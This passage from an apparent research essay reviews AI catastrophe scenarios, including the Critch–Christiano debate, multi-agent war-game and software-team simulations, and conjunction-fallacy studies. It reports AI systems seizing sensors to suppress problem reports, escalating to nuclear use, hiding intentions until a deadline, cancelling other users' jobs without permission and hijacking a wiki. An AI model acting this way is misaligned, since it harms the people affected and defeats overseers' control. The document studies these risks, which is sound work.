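Christiano argued that if each company's AI really wanted to benefit its owners, it would still automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as possible, but it would then hand over the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work hard to secure some for its owners, and it would have warned the board long before that. So the story seemed to need AI systems that were misaligned in the ordinary sense. Critch had even written that the companies' true objectives were opaque products of their training.

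Critch replied with a scene that was missing from the original. An automated chief executive meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer. The chief executive warns that its decisions will drift away from the board's wishes, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree, partly because of antitrust law. The boards lose control even though every automated chief executive has followed its instructions.

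Christiano answered that such a machine *is* misaligned, because it keeps its owners happy day to day while moving further from what they really want. This part of the dispute is mostly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and he thinks a small shortfall can grow under pressure. For Christiano, a system that knows its actions will lead to its owners' deaths and carries on whenever they aren't checking is a central example of the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve.

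But they also disagreed about a fact, namely how much of an advantage a company gains by neglecting people. Christiano thought it was tiny. He compared an economy in which owners reinvest 99% of their income on average with one owner who reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on human needs. If everyone earns the same rate of return, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's wealth has grown by a factor of:

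10,000^(0.95 / 0.99) ≈ 6,900

The owner's share of the economy has fallen by about 31%. Christiano roughly estimated that it would fall by half, so the simplest calculation supports his argument more strongly than his own estimate did. On these numbers, caring about people is affordable for a very long time.

Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but he worried that in the early years a culture focused only on efficiency could gain many small advantages, each too slight to alarm a regulator. Christiano asked for a concrete example of how production-focused firms in rival countries would cooperate better than the countries could. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, and said he would try to address the main confusions in a new post. I don't think that is an adequate answer, because a deal that benefits two firms does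 not explain why their owners starve.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, raised the workshop's question about governments. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together account for roughly 40% of the world's economy. They are willing to regulate companies and invade small countries over threats far smaller than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn the leaders of the danger, and the leaders would have strong reason to prevent it because they would die too. Critch still put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between two or more cultures this century at 10% or more.

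The flash war scenario held up better. One commenter rewrote it with AI systems that are loyal but bad at bargaining. The systems sincerely advise their governments to make hair-trigger threats, the governments agree, and a war begins too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would give such incompetent systems that much power, or that capable systems would fail to forecast the danger. But his doubts concern one identifiable step, and armies have trusted overconfident advisers before.

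The Production Web, by contrast, had a real gap. Critch's boardroom scene explains how owners could lose control of obedient machines, but not why nobody takes control back when the food runs out. His variations could not have revealed this gap, because they changed who automated first and what the banks did but barely changed the disputed stage. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for an alignment newsletter, suggested that the story needs both poorly aligned machines and a failure to coordinate, and would stop being plausible if either problem became much less severe. Critch agreed. That version is still plausible, but it is weaker than a story in which companies serve their owners faithfully.

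Writing the story out did expose a missing step, though it took hostile readers to find it. There was less support for the claim about shared understanding. Critch had thought it obvious that his story was about a failure to bargain, and he apologised when he learned that this had not been clear to readers.

Christiano's story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, appeared the following month and shows how hard it is to infer a cause from visible events. It too has automated factories building parts for other automated factories, cheap goods, and humans who no longer understand the economy. But in his version, people have trained the machines to ensure that no problem is ever reported, and the machines eventually achieve this by seizing the sensors and stopping anyone who interferes. The early years of both stories would look much the same to people living through them, but they would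 need different remedies. Christiano also states which assumptions matter most. He thinks the story would be much scarier if progress were much faster, and significantly less scary if it were much slower, because people would then have time to fix things.

Later work offers several ways to fill the gap. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, addresses the objection that people would notice and coordinate. It argues that once machines outcompete people in most roles, the feedback that now encourages societies to look after humans starts to break down, and that states may use AI to shape what their citizens think. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide, the explanation is political. Robots win legal rights, then hold office and outnumber human voters, so the humans who protest as farmland disappears under solar panels have no power to stop it.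 This story requires governments to give votes to beings that a factory can produce in any number. It also fits the "unintentional" category awkwardly, because machines kill violent protesters "as pests" even though nobody is supposed to have the goal of killing humans.

Critch repaired the argument most directly in October 2024, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, which put the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control at 50%. He now expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines, partly because many of his colleagues have told him that they do. The replacement could then happen even if the machines were perfectly obedient, because they would be obeying those people. This answers Christiano's question about loyal companies, but it makes the outcome depend on what a particular group wants, whereas the original process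 was supposed to run regardless of who took part. One reader objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. Critch expects the automated economy to make the willing minority steadily more powerful. Whether that could happen in time depends on how much of an advantage they gain by neglecting everyone else, a question he and Christiano never settled.

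## The case for simulating the agents together

In a simulation, the researcher specifies the agents, what they can do and how the setting responds, and then lets them act. A run that ends badly produces an ordered log of events, which resembles a scenario except that no writer chose the ending. The researcher can also change one condition and rerun the simulation, as in a test of a single mechanism.

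Critch and Christiano could have simulated the Production Web by building an economy of automated firms, ordering a few of them to set aside 5% of their income for human needs, and seeing whether the others overtook them. But they would first have had to decide how much efficiency a firm gains by neglecting people, which is what they disagreed about. Simulation works best when researchers know the rules of the setting and want to find out how the agents behave in it.

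### How to build one

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a war game for AI agents that other researchers have since reused. The work had five steps:

1. Assign the roles. Eight agents, all running on the same language model, each led an invented nation with its own history and goals. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others wanted to keep it.
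2. List the permitted actions. There were 27, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. An agent could take up to three a day and send as many messages as it liked.
3. Set the order of play. On each of 14 simulated days, every agent wrote down its private reasoning and chose its actions. The program then revealed all the actions at once, and a separate language model described the consequences, which went into the next day's prompts.
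4. Decide how to score the result. Each action earned points for severity, from −2 for opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.
5. Repeat. The researchers ran each version ten times, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Each run began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five models sometimes escalated, in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even in runs that began in peace. Arms races tended to develop, and in rare cases an agent used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, so the study matters mainly for its design.

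An analyst could easily convert the border example by keeping the two states and the stray drone but replacing the fixed response rules with agents that may fire, wait or ask a question. If the fighting spread in 12 of 100 runs, the analyst could compare those with the other 88 and look for the point where the two groups diverge. The eastern agent might, for example, have asked about the drone in most of the 88. A written scenario of the same case would contain only the version that ends in war. Like the ambulance result, the 12% is conditional, because it assumes that a drone has already strayed.

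A test of a single mechanism leaves much less open. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked GPT-4o mini how strongly it favoured an invasion, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts combined five background stories with seven conditions, each with two settings, to make 640 versions, and the model answered each one 100 times. Strong public support at home raised the score by about 26 points, and good odds of victory by about 23. The results are clear, but the model had no opponent. Chupilkin objects that war games played over many turns produce patterns too complicated to reveal simple causes. That objection is fair for any single batch of runs, but a reason to accept the complication is that an agent may behave quite differently after several rounds than it did at the start. Reid and colleagues therefore consider simulation the main tool for testing multi-agent systems before deployment.

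The two methods overlap. Keppo and colleagues' market was itself a small simulation, but it was simple enough that economic theory could predict much of what would happen.

### Nuclear crises between AI leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

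In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. When one side made a move at the nuclear level, the other backed down only 25% of the time. Eight of the options involved giving something up, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing; at most, the models sometimes reduced the violence.

Payne suggests that training may make models able to escalate but not to give in, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that a side that made a concession usually lost territory under the rules of the game. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. If the rules had rewarded both sides for settling, the models might sometimes have done so.

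The rules also affected the number of all-out nuclear wars. Payne wanted to include accidents, so the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. The chance was 5–15% per action, so a side that took ten such actions had a 40–80% chance of at least one accident. All-out war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. The rule is reasonable, since real armies have accidents too, as the Patriot crews in Iraq did. But it makes the total of three wars weak evidence of what the models would choose.

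The most useful result, which nobody wrote into the rules, is that GPT-5.2 played differently when the scenario set a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, because it held back and its opponents took advantage, but it won six of the eight games with one. In one of those eight, it mostly showed restraint for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear strike. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted that GPT-5.2 tended not to follow through on its threats, and had predicted a conventional attack. A safety tester who saw only the games without deadlines would have thought GPT-5.2 the least dangerous of the three models.

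The sample is small, as Payne acknowledges. The deadlines also came with particular stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, so the story rather than the time limit could explain some of the change.

### Fixed tendencies or prompts?

If a deadline can change a model's behaviour this much, a better prompt might too. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this by rerunning Rivera and colleagues' peaceful starting scenario. They used a small Mistral model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. With ordinary settings, its average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, reduced the score to 3.33. The original prompt told each agent to write down its private thoughts before acting, and telling it to make those thoughts about de-escalation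 was even simpler and worked better. The score fell to 2.76, and nuclear actions fell from about six across ten runs to none.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that a user who wants a calmer adviser can get one. A user who wants a tougher adviser can presumably get one too, and the leaders in Critch and Tsimerman's drone story wanted a tougher one. The scoring also ignored whether the nations achieved their goals, so an agent that let its country be overrun could have scored very well. The agents still escalated with the new prompt, though less, with an average escalation score of 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 without it.

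In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) propose a sensible standard for judging whether a model has a tendency of its own. A pattern belongs to the model only if it survives changes that should not matter, such as asking again or listing the options in a different order. They asked eight models questions based on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, repeating each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about how far to escalate, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts.

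The averages were more informative. Of two Chinese models, ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% of its answers on escalation, and GLM in 23%. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed by more than chance would explain. But the averages also depended on the prompt. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when the prompt mentioned a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike.

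Models therefore differ in how readily they escalate, but the difference only shows up in averages over many questions. A defence ministry could use such averages to compare two models, but not to predict what either would recommend in a particular crisis. A single run of a war game is very weak evidence.

### From a surprising result to its cause

Software teams are easier to study than wars, and they provide the best example of what simulation can do. Shen and colleagues found that teams of AI agents could act less safely than one agent running on the same model. Four of those researchers then investigated why. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, sending one home costs $500, and a patient with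 untreated sepsis dies.

The agents had two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not achieve both. The program would face 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 27 of them costs at least:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

A program that stays within $1,000 can treat at most 14 people, so at least half of the patients with sepsis go home to die. The agents had to decide whether staying within budget mattered more than treating those patients.

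In some runs a single agent wrote the program. In others a manager agent divided the work into eight parts, each written by a separate programmer agent that could not talk to the other programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when the team wrote it than when the single agent did. With two older models the gap was about 35 points, and with the two weakest it was 5 points or less.

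The researchers then changed how the team was organised, running each version about 30 times with each model. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, but putting one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's code, usually did. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a document the manager wrote at the start, setting out what a safe system had to do.

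This pattern suggested diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to leave a problem to others when several could act. To check, the researchers had another AI model read the logs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team would have remained if the teams had behaved alike in those three respects.

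| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Advantage left after accounting for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage and most of the safety lead's, but almost none of the document's advantage, so the document must work in some other way. Srinivasan and colleagues think it makes each programmer more cautious about their own part, which would explain why adding the document helps even when there is already a safety lead.

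The researchers saw a group of AI agents produce a bad result, varied the group until they could identify a likely cause, and found a remedy that a company can use. They did not need a scenario writer to predict the result or a theory of AI teams to start from.

The evidence that the three behaviours help explain the gap is good but not conclusive. The model that read the logs had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased it towards finding neglect in the bad runs, although it had to quote evidence. When the agents built a news recommender instead, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at 3 points. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

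### Agents with different users

Those programmers shared a goal, and the person running the team could appoint a safety lead. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent instead served a different user, and the agents had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group food order or a queue for software changes. The study compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone in 77 scenarios.

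In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with jobs to run overnight, and the budget could not cover all the jobs. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. The coordinator achieved 64%. The problem in larger groups resembled diffusion of responsibility. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents acted in groups of four, but only 10% in groups of sixteen.

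Agents running on GPT and Qwen models had a different fault. They cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, because the score was the total value of the finished work. A researcher looking only at the score would have missed the problem, and training agents to raise the score might have increased the interference.

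The remedies depended on the setting. Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget. In 70.5% of the clinic cases, teams running on Opus 5 met the needs of both the urgent patient and the patient who had to move. That rose to 95.3% after the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives, and book before ending the call, a better result than with the coordinator.

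The group orders show how easily a researcher can misjudge a remedy. One user would make a request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but often checked out before the message reached it. The researchers reran the runs in which the order had not followed the request. With Opus 5, 46% of the reruns produced the right order when nothing was changed, so the 47% that did when only a lead agent could check out was little evidence that the restriction helped. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%.

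Paliskara and colleagues point out that a lead is not always available when agents belong to different people. The border example is an extreme case, since neither state would let the other appoint someone to command both armies.

### Three objections

The designer's choices can decide the result. Payne's rules rewarded escalation, and Srinivasan and colleagues chose two goals that no program could meet together. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) goes further by giving only one of two countries nuclear weapons, making retaliation impossible and scripting nine rounds of rising tension. The model chooses only the tenth move, when launching is always the best way to win. A hard case is a reasonable way to test what a model will do under pressure, but a high failure rate in such a case doesn't show how often the pressure will occur. The remedy is to try many scenarios,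 because a single one can mislead, as the gaps of 59 and 3 points for the same model show.

A model may also treat the task as a game. Rivera and colleagues told the agents that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* presented the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. But a model that launches missiles in a board game might well refuse to recommend a launch to a general.

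Payne answers a related worry, that Cold War details in the briefing led the models to act out Cold War history. The three models had the same briefing and behaved very differently, so the details cannot have determined their moves. This is a good reply to the worry about history, but it doesn't show that the models took the stakes seriously, since models that didn't could also play in different styles. The objection about stakes has less force against the software studies, in which the agents wrote real code much as they would at work.

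The third objection is that success in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. Reid and colleagues point out that simulations are short, so they can miss habits that agents develop over months, and that they offer fewer tools and tidier information than a real workplace. Adding realism helps only up to a point, because a more detailed simulation is harder to match to any particular company. It may resemble businesses in general but still be wrong about the one about to use it.

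### Checking simulations against the world

Reid and colleagues accept these limits and treat simulation as the first of four stages. If the results look good, the organisation tests the agents in a sealed copy of their real environment, then in a small pilot with extra human supervision, and then in full use with monitoring. At each stage it checks whether the earlier findings still hold. If they don't, it investigates before continuing. The pilot can mislead too, since the extra supervisors may catch mistakes that nobody will catch in full use.

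One proposal is to multiply the simulation's estimates by a safety factor. If agents fail in 2% of simulated runs and the organisation chooses a factor of 5, it should plan for a 10% failure rate. The factor should be larger when there is less reason to trust the simulation. This is a sensible precaution, but the choice of factor is mostly guesswork, and the method doesn't work for disasters too rare to appear in the simulation, because multiplying an estimate of zero by any factor still gives zero.

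Rare failures are easy to miss. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in 30 runs. Having a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 300 runs, which is expensive. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so running them 300 times would use about a trillion. Reid and colleagues recommend looking for rare failures deliberately, for example by cutting off communication or adding an agent that malfunctions.

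They also recommend comparing the results with baselines, such as a single agent, a human team or the best possible outcome. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) shows the value of a human baseline. Given the same warning, people used the less crowded road, while AI agents kept avoiding it, which left the group worse off. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. Without the human group, a researcher might have attributed the agents' results to the roads. Similarly, Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated crisis between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

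Organisations can also check a simulation against real use by collecting agents' messages and actions after deployment and looking for the failures it predicted. There is usually too much text for people to read, so another model has to sort it. Reid and colleagues advise testing that model against human readers first. Paliskara and colleagues did not do this for their counts of unauthorised interference, so those counts are less certain than their scores. An agent's explanation of its decision needs similar caution, because it may not reflect how the model reached it.

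None of this yet shows how well simulations predict what deployed agents do. To find out, a company could publish how often it expects each kind of failure, based on its simulations, before launching a team of agents, and then count the same failures in the same way after launch. After several dozen launches, researchers could calculate what the safety factor should have been for each system and whether it was similar across systems. If it ranged from 2 to 200, simulated failure rates would be of little use for planning. They might still help in choosing between designs, provided that the safest design in simulation was usually the safest in practice.

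Remedies offer an even better way to test a simulation. A company with hundreds of agent teams could give a randomly chosen half of them a safety lead and compare the improvement with the one in the simulation. Researchers could also check whether a simulation reproduces real incidents, such as the one Paliskara and colleagues mention, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a public wiki. If a simulation with the same models and instructions never produced anything similar, that would be a reason to doubt it.

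Nobody can build up such a record for nuclear war. The closest substitute is to test military simulations on frequent events, such as stray drones and false radar alarms. A simulation that gets these wrong deserves little trust about more serious events, and even one that gets them right would still need further evidence, because GPT-5.2 also looked predictable until it faced a deadline.

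## Does detail make a catastrophe seem more likely than it is?

A story about a drone that loses its signal on a windy night is easier to picture than the phrase "automated escalation", so it may feel more likely. Under the conjunction rule it cannot be, because the story is only one of the ways automated escalation could happen. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's judgements often break this rule. It is harder to establish whether this error distorts views of AI catastrophes, and by how much.

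### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group's estimate should have been lower, because any year with both events is also a year with a suspension, but it was more than three times as high.

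The same thing happened with a question about oil, and with 245 Canadian students who answered a question about floods. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very high answers.

| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% (cause: dramatic price rise) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
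| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (cause: earthquake in California) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suspect the gap was smaller for oil than for Poland because anyone who imagines Americans using 30% less oil will think of higher prices anyway.

The size of the Polish effect is uncertain. Participants chose from nine probability categories, and near the bottom of the scale the categories went from 0.1% straight to 0.5%. An average shift of less than one category could therefore produce the whole difference. The researchers also say they designed their problems to bring out the error, so the results don't show how common it is.

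### Why a cause makes its effect seem more likely

People find it easier to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely the two are together. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that the Soviet Union will invade Poland, and a 40% chance that relations will break down if it does. The chance of both is 0.4%, but the forecaster naturally thinks first of the 40%. Tversky and Kahneman propose that this higher figure acts as an anchor, and that people don't adjust far enough down from it when estimating the chance of both.

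Their best evidence for the role of the causal link comes from a question about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of the students who answered, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the researchers removed the link by asking about one man's heart attack and another man's age, the error rate fell to 29%.

Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Students ranked by likelihood the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the option that he was a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the

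 killing was described as a way to stop the employee talking to the police. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and is not obvious.

Scenario writers look for this kind of detail. When critics in the AI Impacts procedure ask for a more realistic story, many of the writer's revisions will add a cause or a motive, which may make the story more convincing but less probable.

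Tversky and Kahneman did not conclude that scenarios are useless. They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set bounds on its probability. Their objection was to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities. Besides encouraging conjunction errors, this favours outcomes that need a series of likely steps over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a plan with seven steps, each 90% likely to succeed if the earlier ones have, sounds safe. Its chance of success is:

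0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

A plan with enough steps will probably fail, even if each step is likely to succeed. Readers who judge how likely a catastrophe is by how well it works as a story will therefore tend to overrate one that follows a single smooth path and underrate one that could happen in dozens of awkward ways.

### Is it only a misunderstanding?

In the most famous test of the conjunction rule, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% of the students chose the second.

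Two other psychologists, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, thought much of the problem came from the wording of the question. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) summarises the objection that ordinary people may not use "probability" and "and" as psychologists do. A person might take "probable" to mean "plausible", or take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues".

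There was already some evidence against this explanation. Tversky and Kahneman had offered students $25 if a sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the students who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, even though the shorter sequence must come up whenever the longer one does. The instructions didn't use the words "probability" or "and".

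Hertwig and Kahneman later ran experiments together, with a third psychologist as arbiter, and got mixed results. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the work with 1,032 people. Each participant read about Linda and estimated how many of 100 people like her fitted a single description. The average was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". It was 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists", which was worded to rule out the reading "everyone in either group". The ambiguity of "and" therefore doesn't explain the Linda result.

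But participants did not make this error about a second character, James, who had grown up in a bohemian family. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans and 15.2 were both Republicans and artists. The effect is real, but it depends on the content, and a fitting detail does not always produce it. Both characters are personality sketches, so this replication supports the forecasting results only indirectly.

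The critics were on firmer ground about format. In another version of the health survey, students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Tversky and Kahneman found that small changes helped a great deal:

| What the students did | Share who made the error |
|---|---|
| Estimated both percentages | 65% |
| Also estimated the percentage over 55 first | 31% |
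| Estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages | 25% |
| Made both changes | 11% |

According to a comment under *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Gigerenzer reduced the error rate to 13% with a similar change from probabilities to counts.

Counting probably did not prevent the error about Linda in the replication because each participant saw only one description. Counts help people notice that one group contains another, but only if they are thinking about both groups. Statistical training seems to have the same limit. Only 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses made the error when they rated both statements about Linda, but trained people did no better than others when they saw just one. Someone who reads a scenario usually sees only the detailed story, without the bare outcome to compare it with.

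### Which estimate is wrong?

The forecasters' two averages contradict each other, but that doesn't show which one was mistaken. Suppose one group estimates the chance that a house will flood this year, and another estimates the chance that it will flood because the river at the end of the street bursts its banks. The second group may reasonably give the higher answer, because its question mentioned the river. The first group's estimate would then be too low because they hadn't considered that there might be a river.

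The forecasters who read about Poland may have learned something in the same way. If 0.47% was about right for an invasion followed by a suspension, then a suspension for any reason was at least that likely, and the other group's estimate of 0.14% was far too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but both estimates were so small that this barely helps us judge between them.

Tversky and Kahneman say that people may overestimate events that fit a familiar pattern, underestimate events that don't, or do both. Another comment under *Conjunction Fallacy* concludes that a forecaster who understands the bias still can't tell which estimate to correct, or by how much.

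New information can't fully explain why detail raises estimates, though. Most people already know that older men have more heart attacks, and the students in the health survey could see both questions, yet many still gave the smaller group the higher figure. Mentioning a familiar cause can therefore raise an estimate even when it gives people no new information.

Tversky later developed a more general account with Derek Koehler, which they called support theory. Its central claim is that people assign probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If *s* is the support for a description, the judged probability of A rather than B is:

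*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Suppose that "a flash war this decade" has a support of 1 for some reader, and "no flash war this decade" has a support of 19. The reader judges the probability of a flash war to be 1/20, or 5%. The description "a flash war this decade that starts with a stray drone, a false radar alarm, a cyberattack or anything else" covers exactly the same events, but each named cause brings reasons to mind. If the longer description has a total support of 2 and the support for no flash war stays at 19, the judged probability becomes 2/21, or about 9.5%.

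In the Linda studies, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to rate how probable it was that Linda was a bank teller, and another to rate how probable it was that she was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The two statements mean the same thing, but on a nine-point scale the first averaged 3.3 and the second 3.9.

Support theory doesn't show which description leads to the better estimate. Naming the causes may remind people of real dangers, much as a list of reasons why a car won't start affects which faults people consider. It may also lead them to overestimate a danger they had already taken into account.

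If the probabilities given to mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%, some of them must be too high. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada and Japan. Each future came to seem more likely as the experts imagined it, and afterwards the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%.

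The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better, were more prone to this than the hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory. The foxes' open-mindedness seems to have made them easier to persuade, because they could see how each story might come true.

The excess only becomes visible if somebody adds up the estimates. A workshop might write detailed stories about a border and then judge war to be 30% likely, an armed standoff 50% and a lasting settlement 70%. Only one of these outcomes can happen, so the total of 150% is too high. Dividing each figure by 1.5 gives 20%, 33% and 47%, which add up to 100%, although the three estimates may not have been inflated equally. If the workshop had written only the war story, it would have had no sign that 30% was too high.

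### What stories about AI do to readers

Warnings about AI can change opinions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed news headlines to samples drawn from 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But headlines contain very little detail, so these results show the effect of a warning rather than a detailed story.

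In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts, giving 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about severe risks. After reading it, people had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive for the belief most closely related to catastrophe, that humans might lose control of AI. The change in views about testing is less certain than the change in views about society, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading.

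A much larger shift occurred at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Nate Soares co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 attendees. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. The median estimate after the event was 70%. The audience had chosen to come, and the study had no comparison group.

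The difference between newcomers and experts fits either explanation of the Polish result. Newcomers had the most to learn, so good information would have changed their views the most. They also knew the fewest counterarguments, so mere persuasion would have had the same effect.

In the one experiment that compared a vivid AI scenario with other reading, the scenario did not clearly change beliefs more than the other passages did. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and randomly assigned each to read one of four passages. One was an emotionally charged story of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and another was an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Beliefs shifted only slightly, and no passage had a clearly larger effect. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization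 of events".

The study was too small to rule much out. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Groups of that size give a good chance of detecting a difference between two passages only if it is at least 0.8 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for a few minutes' reading.

A bigger catastrophe doesn't necessarily worry people more. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that nearby harms, such as losing a job, arouse more concern than extinction does. They are campaigners looking for messages that work, and concern is not a probability estimate. A person can worry more about burglary than about nuclear war without thinking either is likely.

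Detail can even count against a story. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives under a policy disaster. They tested it on cuts to science funding and a cyberattack against satellites. Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same topic did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations.

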